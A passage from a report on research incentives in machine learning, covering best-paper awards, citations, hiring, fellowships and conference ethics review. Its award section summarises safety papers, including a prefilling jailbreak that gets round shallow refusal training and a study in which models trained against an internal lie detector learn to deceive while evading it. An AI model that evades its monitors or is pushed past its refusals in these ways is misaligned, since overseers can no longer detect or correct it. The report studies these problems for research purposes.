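A few senior researchers choose the best papers at each conference, and they can read far more closely than ordinary reviewers, who have many submissions to review. If the field's leaders admire capability results more than safety results, their choices should show it. From 2023 to 2026, the main conferences gave their top award (called "best paper" or "outstanding paper", depending on the conference and year) to 47 research papers.

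The table sorts these papers by main aim, based on what the authors or the committee wrote about them. The capability and safety categories follow the earlier definitions. Theory papers explain or prove something about learning, evaluation papers measure what existing systems or methods can do, and "other" covers everything else, such as designing proteins or surveying wildlife. The last column gives the number of safety awards expected if committees ignored the topic, which is each year's number of awards multiplied by safety's share of accepted papers in the 2026 census.

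| Year | Capability method | Theory | Evaluation | Other | Safety | All awards | Safety awards expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 2024 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.7 |
| 2026 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 47 | 2.2 |

Safety papers won two awards, almost exactly the number expected. Committees also named 14 runners-up and honourable mentions at the 2025 and 2026 meetings. One of these was a safety paper, which matches the expected number.

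Two awards out of 47 are too few to rule out anything except an extreme bias for or against safety papers. If committees were half as likely to choose a safety paper as any other paper, safety papers would win two or more of the awards about 30% of the time. If committees were twice as likely to choose a safety paper, safety papers would win two or fewer about 19% of the time.

The result also depends on how borderline papers are counted. ICML's *Outstanding Paper Awards* for 2023 include a method for hiding a detectable signal in a language model's text, so that people can tell who or what wrote it. This reduces some harms from AI, but mostly harms that people cause with it. The other four borderline winners are about auditing whether a model leaks private data, stealing part of a commercial model to show that it can be done, giving guarantees about how reliable predictions are, and comparing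 what happens inside two networks. Counting all five as safety would raise the total to seven, or 15% of the awards. But the same broad definition would also raise safety's share of accepted papers, so the higher total wouldn't show that committees favour safety.

Theorists won about a third of the awards, including half of those in 2026. Their success is harder to explain by the argument that the system rewards whatever is easy to score, because they have no leaderboards to compete on. One of NeurIPS's best papers in 2026 settled a question from the 1990s about how precisely a program can learn from examples. But theorists, like privacy researchers, have an agreed standard of evidence, since other experts can check a proof.

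Capability methods still won more awards than any other category. In 2024 they took all four main-track prizes at NeurIPS, including the runners-up. Money helps win some of these awards. The NeurIPS 2025 committee gave a best-paper award to a paper on a small change in the design of language models, which the team had tested on more than 30 variants. The committee said such work needs industrial-scale computing power, and praised the team for publishing the results when others no longer do.

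### What the safety winners had in common

In 2024 ICML gave an award to a paper on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a judge who couldn't read the story had to choose between them. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because more persuasive debaters could easily have misled them.

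*Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which won at ICLR the following year (2025), explains why a model's safety training is so easy to get around. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that this training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. A model learns to begin with something like "I can't help", and the rest of the refusal follows. If an attacker gets the model to start with "Sure, here is how", the training has much less effect on what comes next. One of the team's remedies is to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal.

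The ICLR (2025) committee ranked its finalists on factors such as theoretical insight, practical impact, writing and experimental rigour. The paper did well on these, likely because it offers one explanation for several known attacks, tests it, and derives a fix.

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Mohammad Taufeeque and three co-authors, received an honourable mention at ICML 2026. They studied what happens when developers train a model against a lie detector that reads its internal signals. The model had to write code in a setting where it could cheat to earn a higher score, and it lost points when the detector flagged it as deceptive. A model trained this way may learn to fool the detector instead of becoming honest. Some models kept deceiving openly, while others changed their internal signals or their answers so that the detector missed the deception. A strong penalty for detected deception,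 combined with a limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point, reduced the problem.

*Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee liked the paper's combination of experiments and proofs and thought the problem important. The committee's one reservation was that talk of deception and honesty can seem "somewhat anthropomorphic". A capability paper would rarely attract that criticism, but this paper still made the list.

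All three papers contain careful experiments with clear numerical results, which is some support for the view that safety work has to look like ordinary machine learning to succeed. But they won with work on central safety problems, namely supervising stronger systems and detecting deception.

### Awards outside the main research tracks

Work on harm has done much better in the smaller tracks, for datasets and for position papers, which argue for a view. NeurIPS gave four top awards for datasets and benchmarks from 2023 to 2025. One went to a collection of climate simulations, and the other three were about harm or alignment:

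- *DecodingTrust* tested GPT models for problems such as toxic answers, unfairness and leaks of private data. According to Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, it found GPT-4 usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard tests but easier to jailbreak, perhaps because it follows misleading instructions more precisely.
- PRISM records how people from 75 countries judge language models' answers. Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*, stress its value for studying disagreements about what a model should do.
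- *Artificial Hivemind* found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Its authors call this a long-term safety risk, though many safety researchers would class it as a problem of culture or creativity.

The committee praised *Artificial Hivemind*, a benchmark paper, for addressing social challenges "rather than solely improving technical performance". Committees are rarely this direct about valuing more than performance.

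ICML's position-paper awards show a similar pattern. Three of the four papers recognised in 2025 and 2026, including one honourable mention, are about harm from AI, and all three criticise existing research on preventing it. One of the 2025 winners, by Sanchaita Hazra and two co-authors, argues that safety researchers pay too little attention to the future of work. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won in 2026 for arguing that the methods used to stop models from producing harmful text could also help governments censor. The honourable mention went to a paper arguing that technical research on deepfakes neglects the victims of fake sexual images.

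A safety researcher can win these awards without proposing a new method. The awards are weaker evidence about career prospects, because an employer may value a prize for a position paper less than one for a research paper.

### How the committees choose

An award committee only considers papers that someone has put forward. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a first list of 36 papers. Area chairs had flagged 20 of them and reviewers had given 17 very high scores, with only one paper in both groups. Twelve committee members then took three papers each and consulted experts in the area. Seven members put nothing forward, and the other five put forward one paper each. The committee voted on those five papers, and three received an award.

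Asking experts in the area should help a safety paper whose importance isn't obvious to outsiders. It could also hurt an unconventional one because, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, some of the best research is controversial among experts in its own area. The committee also knew who the authors were, so papers from famous laboratories may have had an advantage. One member suggested hiding the names, but the committee thought this would be difficult once the accepted papers were public.

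ICML did hide the names in 2026. Its program chairs chose 53 candidates from all eight of the conference's broad subject areas, because scoring standards differ between areas, and then cut the list to 22. Choosing from every area protects fields with strict reviewers. The chairs also looked for papers likely to matter for a long time and to interest people outside a "niche subcommunity". That preference for broad interest could count against a small topic like scheming, which few outsiders follow, although *The Obfuscation Atlas* got through.

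### Do talks and awards bring citations?

Papers that conferences select for a talk do end up with more citations. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025) gives the median number for each type of presentation:

| Conference | Oral | Spotlight | Poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 23.5 | 15 | 12 |
| NeurIPS | 54 | 13 | 14 |
| ICML | 48 | 24 | 6 |

The medians combine papers from many years, which makes them hard to compare. ICML used to give every accepted paper a talk, so many of its orals are old papers that have been cited for a decade, while many of its posters are recent. The other two conferences have also quickly added thousands of new posters. A fair comparison would match papers from the same conference and year.

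Averages are even less reliable here. NeurIPS spotlights average 193 citations, but more than a third of that comes from the paper that introduced the transformer, which has 184,033. Without it, the average would be 124, not far above the 110 for posters.

Many of the most influential papers were posters. One was Ouyang and colleagues' paper on training with human feedback, the most cited paper from NeurIPS 2022. The most cited paper from ICLR 2018 was also a poster, and it was about safety, at least under a broad definition. It describes a way to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples and has more than 15,000 citations. This fits Cortes and Lawrence's finding that reviewers are poor at identifying the best of the papers they accept. Authors may be better judges of their own work. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues,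 2026) cites research in which authors' rankings of their own papers tracked later citations more closely than review scores did.

Even a fair comparison of orals and posters wouldn't show that talks cause citations, because committees try to select good papers, which would have attracted more readers anyway. Some of these papers were famous as preprints before the committee met.

Comparing winners with losing finalists would be a better test of whether awards increase citations. In 2026 the three conferences gave main-track awards or honourable mentions to 16 papers and passed over 25 others on the final shortlists. The two groups should be of similar quality, so if the winners gained many more citations after the announcement, the award would be a likely cause. The conferences would have to share the names of the losing finalists. One year has too few papers, but several years together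 might be enough.

Prizes for lasting influence can't serve as evidence here, because the committees use citations to choose the winners. ICML picked its 2026 Test of Time winner, a 2016 paper on reinforcement learning, from a shortlist based on citations and reputation. The 2024 and 2025 winners were also capability papers. This is unsurprising, since there was very little safety research at the main conferences ten years earlier.

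### What an award is worth to someone choosing a project

Wen and colleagues write that best-paper awards have a large effect on careers and on the rankings of institutions. That is probably true for the winners, but the chance of winning is so small that it should hardly matter to someone deciding what to work on. The 16 papers recognised in 2026 came from about 19,800 accepted papers, or one in 1,240. If an award were worth as much as 30 acceptances, and an acceptance were worth 100 points as in the earlier examples, the chance of an award would add only 2.4 points to the expected value of an accepted paper.

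A student in a leading group may have a much better chance than this. Awards can also influence people who will never win one by showing them what senior researchers respect. A student who hears that a paper on jailbreaks won at ICLR may worry less that a safety topic will look unserious on a CV. This effect could be larger than the direct one, but it is very hard to measure.

### What employers ask for

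Companies differ in how much weight they put on conference papers, at least in public. Meta's job advertisements for research scientists in 2024 and 2025 often listed first-author papers at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR among the preferred qualifications. In the same period, Anthropic told applicants to put independent research, a good blog post or open-source software at the top of their CVs. It also said that about half of its technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience when they joined.

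Job advertisements are weak evidence of how companies choose whom to hire. A company can welcome applicants without papers and still hire mostly people who have them, because those people often do well in interviews. A preference for conference papers doesn't by itself favor capability research, since an applicant with three safety papers at ICML meets Meta's criterion as well as one with three papers on image generation. But the safety researcher is at a disadvantage if the papers took longer to write or appeared somewhere the employer doesn't count. And if a company has ten openings for people who improve its models and one for someone who tests them, capability skills are worth more on the job market even if the hiring criteria are identical.

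Universities usually ask for a CV, a research statement and letters of reference. In *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016), Way, Larremore and Clauset studied faculty hiring at 205 North American departments. The strongest influences were how much candidates had published and how prestigious their old university was compared with the new one. The study is evidence that output counts, but it covers all of computer science and predates nearly all safety research at the main conferences.

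University rankings may add to the pressure to publish at conferences. CSRankings, a well-known ranking of computer-science departments, uses neither citations nor opinion surveys. It counts papers at selected conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If a professor writes a paper with three students, the department gets a quarter of a point. To combine several research areas, the site takes a geometric mean:

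score = ((*a*₁ + 1) × (*a*₂ + 1) × … × (*a*ₙ + 1))^(1/*n*)

where each *a* is the department's credit in one area and *n* is the number of areas.

This formula counts a safety paper the same as a capability paper at the same conference. But a long report on how a model might deceive its developers, published only on the authors' website, adds nothing to the department's score, however many people read it. The ranking therefore gives departments no reason to avoid safety research, but it does give them a reason to prefer the kinds that conferences accept. It is unclear how much this affects hiring, since a department can care about its rank without choosing candidates to improve it.

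### Fellowships as a second route

People who want to do safety research can also start with a fellowship. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began in 2021 and is based in Berkeley, California. Fellows work with an experienced safety researcher for about ten weeks, and some receive funding to continue for several months. Mentors choose their own fellows, often by setting a research task, so someone with no conference papers can win a place by doing the task well. The fellowship gives newcomers some of the career value of a conference paper without the risk that reviewers will reject their work.

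In 2024 the MATS fellowship surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied (46% of the alumni), 78% were working on alignment, some of them independently rather than in a job. Alumni with good news may have been more likely to reply. The figure for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Even 90% wouldn't show what the fellowship achieved, because people who apply to MATS already want to work on safety. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

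The fellowship is only a partial alternative to the conference system, because many fellows want conference papers too. A paper helps if they later apply for a doctorate or to a company that asks for publications, and university mentors need papers for their own careers. John Hughes and Dan Valentine co-wrote the prize-winning debate paper through MATS. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety non-profit FAR.AI, co-wrote *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Fellows can get into safety research without a conference paper, but they may still choose projects with the next ICML deadline in mind.

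## What ethics statements and ethics reviews have changed

Since 2020 the main conferences have asked authors to consider how their research could do harm, and have let reviewers refer worrying papers to ethics reviewers. Supporters hope these rules will lead researchers to reflect on harm and choose different projects. There is some evidence that authors reflect, but very little that they choose different projects.

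### From a compulsory statement to a checklist

NeurIPS acted first, taking up a proposal that a group of computer scientists had made in 2018. For its 2020 meeting, it required every paper to include a section on the work's possible social consequences, good and bad. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it didn't apply.

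The chairs dropped the requirement a year later, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced it with a checklist on reproducibility, data, research ethics and other topics. One question was whether authors had discussed any negative effects on society, but omitting this discussion was not a reason for rejection. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, though the chairs allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements.

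ICML moved in the opposite direction, from 2023 guidelines based on the NeurIPS checklist to a required, separate impact statement at the end of each paper. Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) describes the stock text that ICML offered to authors with little to say. They could write that their work had many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warned them to think first about whether something needed discussing.

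Nobody seems to have published a count of how many authors use the stock text, though its fixed wording would be easy to find with a text search of the accepted papers. A high count wouldn't prove that authors are thoughtless, because many papers have no particular consequence to discuss.

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but no separate section. Under its code of ethics, authors should consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people, including through misuse. The conference won't accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

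Authors can fill in the checklist very briefly. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A" to the question of whether it discusses both positive and negative impacts. It explains that it covers benefits, such as a more efficient way to diagnose training problems, but no misuse, because its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. That is a fair answer for such a paper, although many capability researchers could also say that their methods help people understand networks.

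ICML's two highest overall ratings are for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and it lists unaddressed or incompletely addressed ones among the reasons for the two lowest. Both conferences also tell reviewers to reward authors, not punish them, for being open about possible harms. Reviewers may find these instructions hard to reconcile when an author admits to a harm but can't fix it, since they could reward the candour or mark the harm as unaddressed. ICML's form has no separate score for candour, so any reward depends on the reviewer.

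Researchers who work on general capabilities have the fewest obligations under these rules. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should identify risks that come directly from their methods, data or applications. Risks from general-purpose methods that people apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways" may fall outside the scope of a paper, and authors needn't address them fully. This is partly sensible, because the inventor of a faster training algorithm can't list everything people will do with it. But a lot of capability research consists of general-purpose methods, and the risks that worry safety researchers most are often ones that others call speculative.

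### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The average statement was 169 words long, and the median was 138. To find authors who had opted out, the team treated every statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the other 361. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10%. Counting none of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs would lower the figure to 7%, and counting all of them would raise it to 11%.

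Engagement depended heavily on the subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they needn't.

The average statement also contained more synonyms of "positive" (4.6) than of "negative" (3.6), and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author can praise a method without using any of the listed words, for example by saying that hospitals might use it. Still, 80% of the statements contained at least one negative word, whereas 98% of the highly cited papers from 2019 and earlier that Birhane and colleagues studied didn't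 mention harm. A negative word isn't always an admission of harm, but the difference is so large that the requirement must have led many authors to write about harm when they otherwise wouldn't have.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. The paper won a best-paper award, so such a long and candid statement evidently didn't put off the committee. OpenAI still went on to build more capable models.

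Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of 300 statements closely. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the study, the most common concerns were bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), followed by the environment and interpretability (10% each) and jobs (6%). Some authors omitted or denied negative consequences, or mentioned them only in passing.

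In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on their ethics statement, and just under half spent less than one. But 16% asked someone outside their team for help, and some who supported the requirement said thinking the question through was the most valuable part.

### When the statement became optional

The 2021 rule change made it possible to see how many authors would discuss harm without being required to. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact". They found a statement in 768 papers (32.9%), compared with 90% whose authors had attempted one the year before.

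The search may have missed some discussions. The team read a dozen of the papers without a match and found none that had been overlooked, but a check that small could easily miss an error rate of one in ten. The page limit also gave authors a new reason to leave the discussion out. But these two factors alone can't explain so steep a fall, and many of the 2020 authors probably wrote a statement only because they had to.

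Liu and colleagues then read a random 231 of the statements:

| What the authors did | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Discussed positive effects, though NeurIPS had asked about negative ones | 36% |
| Warned against using the work in the wrong setting or for the wrong task | 18% |
| Said that malicious people could misuse it | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce the harm | 11% |
| Said that theoretical work has no effect on society | 7.8% |
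| Carried out a way to reduce the harm | 2.2% |

Many authors left the harms they named for others to address, such as the method's users or researchers who might study it later. Only five of the 231 papers reported doing something about a harm they had named. One of those five teams was worried about the energy needed to train transformers and responded with an algorithm that made them more efficient. That is also capability research, so it wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks the field is moving too fast.

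Music technology offers a rough comparison of optional and compulsory statements. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that 37 of 133 papers at one 2024 conference used an optional extra page for ethics, and that 29 of them discussed a possible harm. Another conference required a statement, and 49 of its 50 AI-related papers had one. Many of these statements only addressed the items in the instructions, which asked about funding, conflicts of interest and consent. A requirement can get nearly everyone to write a statement, but authors tend to cover only what they are asked about.

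Companies may also have reasons not to mention some harms. Barnett and colleagues looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, most of which had an author from industry. Only 13 had an ethics statement. Two of those statements mentioned copyright, compared with 13 of the 29 useful statements at the conference with the optional page. The team suspects that companies are wary of even acknowledging copyright infringement. The same might be true of other harms that could lead to a lawsuit.

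### Who flags a paper and who decides

A reviewer or area chair flags a paper for ethics review by ticking a box and choosing an area of concern. The conference then finds ethics reviewers with relevant expertise. They write comments, the authors can reply, and the original reviewers and area chair take the exchange into account. NeurIPS says that only its main program committee accepts or rejects papers, and that it rarely rejects a paper for grossly violating the code of ethics.

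These are the published totals, with the ICLR shares based on the number of papers reviewed:

| Conference | Papers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 | 4.37% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 | 3.77% |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 3.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 | 5.9% |

The 2022 and 2023 NeurIPS figures come from NeurIPS (2023). *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, an earlier report by that year's ethics chairs (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), gives 500 for 2022. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published comparable figures for later years. The two ICLR counts may not be fully comparable, because the first came from the chairs and the second from researchers who searched the public reviews.

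Many flags turn out to be mistaken. Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of 419 flagged papers in the main track. In the datasets track, they confirmed an issue in 31 of 81 flagged papers and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four. Language-processing conferences have had the same problem. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review and four were recommended for rejection. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers to justify each flag and warn that too many flags could hold back valuable research.

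Reviewers also rarely flag the same papers. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that only 8 of 9,122 submissions had flags from more than one reviewer. The experiment in which two committees reviewed the same 882 papers provides better evidence. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they had only three in common. That is more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

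When two ethics reviewers assessed a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, both found one in 39%, and they disagreed in the other 26%.

In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of the 265 flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often. The chairs rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, and all eight that they accepted on condition of changes eventually appeared. Some of the gap in acceptance rates may come from reviewers lowering their scores over ethics. But Bengio and colleagues say that some reviewers flagged papers because they didn't like them, so part of the gap may reflect weaker papers.

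### What the flags are about

The flags in the main track of NeurIPS were about the following areas. A paper can have several, and in 2022 reviewers often named none:

| Area of concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Harmful applications | 52 | 47 | 76 |
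| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Research practice, such as approval for studies of people | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Breach of the code of ethics | – | – | 53 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| **All flagged papers** | 265 | 362 | 395 |

Part of the jump in flags for discrimination probably reflects a change in the form rather than in what worried reviewers. In 2022 reviewers left the area blank for 80 papers and chose "I don't know" for another 38, but from 2023 they had to name an area.

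A large share of the flags concern data, privacy and consent. Privacy, research practice and legal compliance together made up 41% of the concerns in 2021 and 32% in 2023. These issues matter more in the datasets track, where the disputes that Luccioni and colleagues describe were about consent, anonymity, biometric data and copying material from the web.

None of the areas of concern that reviewers can choose from is specifically about the risks of more capable AI. A reviewer worried about those risks would probably have to choose "harmful applications". In 2021, ethics reviewers often raised a similar concern, that systems could generate text, faces or voices realistic enough for misinformation.

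Ethics reviewers were reluctant to blame a single paper for a problem that its whole field shares. Liu and colleagues read 96 public ethics reviews of 50 NeurIPS papers from 2021. One reviewer wrote that the issues with a new image generator came from the general topic, not the paper's specific advance. Another argued that a paper on a large vision model shouldn't be singled out for using well-established datasets. This is fair to individual researchers, since one more paper on image generation makes little difference. But if every team can say the same, nobody is held responsible for the direction of the field. Capability research as a whole has the same problem, because each paper adds only slightly to what AI systems can do.

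Ethics review could be harder on some safety research than on capability research. Safety researchers often publish attacks, and inadequate disclosure of security flaws was one of the common problems in 2021. One ethics reviewer asked a team to remove an example attack from its paper, and another said that a paper on a privacy attack should ideally have included a defence. These requests are reasonable, but a team that improves a model's mathematical reasoning will seldom get similar ones. Nobody appears to have counted how often reviewers flag safety papers, so it is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter.

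### What authors do after a rejection

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether flags change the research itself. They followed flagged papers that ICLR had not published, because the original reviewers have no power over authors who resubmit elsewhere. If the authors had accepted a criticism, the next version should show it.

The team collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with about 185,000 public reviews, and found 2,498 papers with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched a database of academic papers for later versions of them, using key terms and authors' names as well as titles because authors often rename a paper before resubmitting it. The team found 601 likely matches, read each pair, and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project.

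They then found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and sorted the papers by what had changed:

| Change between the two versions | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
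| Mainly methods, such as the data, model or tests | 5 | 1% |

The authors changed the research itself in 17% of cases, for example by removing identifying details, adding a safety evaluation, obtaining consent or restricting access to data.

The study doesn't estimate the effect of a flag on acceptance. Going by its counts, ICLR presumably accepted 641 of the flagged papers, or 26%, a little below the conference's average acceptance rate of about 30% for those years. The gap for comparable papers is probably smaller, because 44% of the flags came from 2026, when ICLR accepted a smaller share of papers than usual. If flags reduce the chance of acceptance at ICLR, the effect is probably modest.

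The 17% could overstate how often flags change research, because researchers often add tests or collect more data between submissions and the team had no comparison group of papers without flags. It could also be too low, because the study misses any project that researchers abandoned after a flag. The team found no match for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. If flags had led researchers to abandon 100 of those, the share who changed course would rise from 17% to 32%.

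Some of the flags were probably mistaken, so the research in those papers did not need to change. If 35% of the flags were unfounded, as both ethics reviewers judged in 2021, the 76 papers with real changes would be about 26% of those with a genuine problem, compared with 17% of all flagged papers.

The team also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions in their replies, when reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of the next version of the paper. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a higher score than the others did, so the authors had more to gain from answering the other reviewers' technical complaints.

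The team invited 25 researchers to be interviewed, and three agreed. One had mostly added tables and metrics. Another had cut a contested part of the paper, rewritten the introduction and recruited 5,000 people for more annotation, but still thought the main criticism had been about presentation. The third, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results almost unchanged, compared review to a "coin flip". Three people can't represent the field, but their accounts resemble those of the researchers who told Bhatt and colleagues that they reframe the same results for different reviewers.

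This helps explain a more encouraging result from 2021. In the public reviews that Liu and colleagues read, authors who replied to an ethics reviewer always agreed to at least some of the suggestions. Most of those papers had been accepted, and the authors replied before knowing the decision. It is also easy to agree to add a paragraph, and two thirds of the reviews asked for additions, while only 6% asked the authors to remove something.

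Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper. The experiment with two NeurIPS committees suggests this might matter, because if the next reviewers have only about a 13% chance of flagging the same paper, authors can usually ignore the concern without anyone raising it again.

### Do the rules make authors reflect?

The rules have made authors write more about harm. The outside advice some teams sought and the work that went into the GPT-3 statement suggest that some authors also thought more about it.

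Most authors probably reflected only briefly. Someone who spends an hour on a paragraph just before the deadline can notice an overlooked harm, but can't investigate it. Hullman points out that machine-learning researchers have little training in predicting social consequences and little incentive to be frank about bad ones. Hullman suggests that they discuss possible harms when they review earlier research, citing people who have studied those harms. A commenter replied that authors would just copy the same citations from paper to paper.

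The commenter also suggested a good experiment, which was to excuse a random half of NeurIPS papers from including a statement and compare the two groups a year later. The main difficulty is deciding what to compare. Counting the harms each paper caused would be hopeless, but researchers could ask authors in both groups which risks they had considered and whether they had changed anything as a result. No conference appears to have tried this.

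### Do they change which projects researchers choose?

By the time a reviewer sees a paper, its authors have chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. An ethics flag can therefore affect which project researchers choose only if they expect it, or remember it when they start their next project.

The formula for expected reward per month can be used to estimate how strong that incentive is. At NeurIPS in 2021, the acceptance rate was 25.6% without a flag and 16% with one, a reduction of about three eighths. If a flag causes that whole reduction, and a paper with a 27% chance of acceptance has a 4% chance of being flagged, its overall chance of acceptance falls only to 26.6%. A statement that takes two hours adds almost nothing to a project of several months. These effects are too small to make researchers switch from capability research to safety research.

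The result is different for topics that attract many flags. If half of face-recognition papers drew one, their chance of acceptance would fall to about 22%, enough to make some researchers reconsider the topic. The 50% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the flag causes the entire gap in acceptance rates. So the rules could steer researchers away from a few sensitive applications without affecting general capability research.

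Specific rules about data have the best chance of changing what researchers do. NeurIPS publishes a list of datasets that their creators have withdrawn, and authors can usually switch to another dataset. One team promised to switch in 2021 after an ethics reviewer objected to a collection of 80 million small images, which the team said it had used only because an earlier paper had. In the datasets track, the share of papers with an ethics flag fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The 2023 ethics chairs interpreted the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but submissions to the track more than doubled that year, and the newcomers may have been working with less sensitive data.

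The rules may have had more influence on projects indirectly. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started their own ethics reviews and gave the NeurIPS process as one reason. Such reviews can take place when an organisation approves or funds a project, while the researchers can still choose a different one. Luccioni and colleagues don't report how many projects those reviews changed.

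## Reforms that have been tried or proposed

Ethics rules barely change the expected reward per month, *p* × (*v* + *k*) / *c*. Other reforms affect it more directly. Conferences can raise the chance of acceptance for neglected kinds of work, change how reviewers judge papers, or limit how many papers people submit. Funders can also pay for safety research outside the conferences. Conferences adopted most of their recent reforms to cope with the large number of submissions, not to help safety research, so the effect on safety research must largely be inferred.

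### Widening what counts as a contribution

For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS asked everyone submitting to the main track to choose one of five contribution types. NeurIPS (2026) expected most authors to choose General. The other four are:

- Theory
- Use-Inspired, for work shaped by the needs of a real application
- Concept & Feasibility, for a very new idea that is too big to test fully in one paper
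- Negative Results

Reviewers use the same form for all five paper types but interpret its criteria differently for each. For example, someone reviewing a Use-Inspired paper should expect unfamiliar datasets.

The last two types come closest to the work that critics say conferences neglect. A new account of how models might learn to deceive people could fit Concept & Feasibility if it had strong early evidence. A paper showing that a trusted safeguard doesn't work could be a Negative Result, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that such a paper needn't offer a fix. This guidance could help people who publish attacks, since reviewers sometimes ask them for a defence as well.

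But both types have a high bar for significance and originality. A negative result has to contradict something that many researchers believe, so a team whose safeguard fails as most experts expected would do better to choose General. Both types are also equally useful for capability research. One of the conference's examples of Concept & Feasibility is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, the image-recognition design that ran badly on standard chips. The paper tested the design mainly on handwritten digits and similar images.

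NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many authors chose each type or how their papers fared. Even with those numbers, it would be hard to tell whether the types helped, because authors choose their own type and the boldest authors may pick the riskiest types. A better test would give the same papers to two groups of reviewers, one using the General guidelines and the other using the Negative Results guidelines.

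The Evaluations & Datasets track makes a bigger change. It grew out of the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS opened in 2021. NeurIPS now counts audits and stress tests of existing evaluations as contributions, and tells reviewers of benchmark papers that "beating a baseline is not required". Authors who submit a new dataset must also explain what claims about AI systems it can support. For a safety researcher with a good test and no new method, these rules raise *p* and lower *c*. Work on harm won most of the top awards in the older track.

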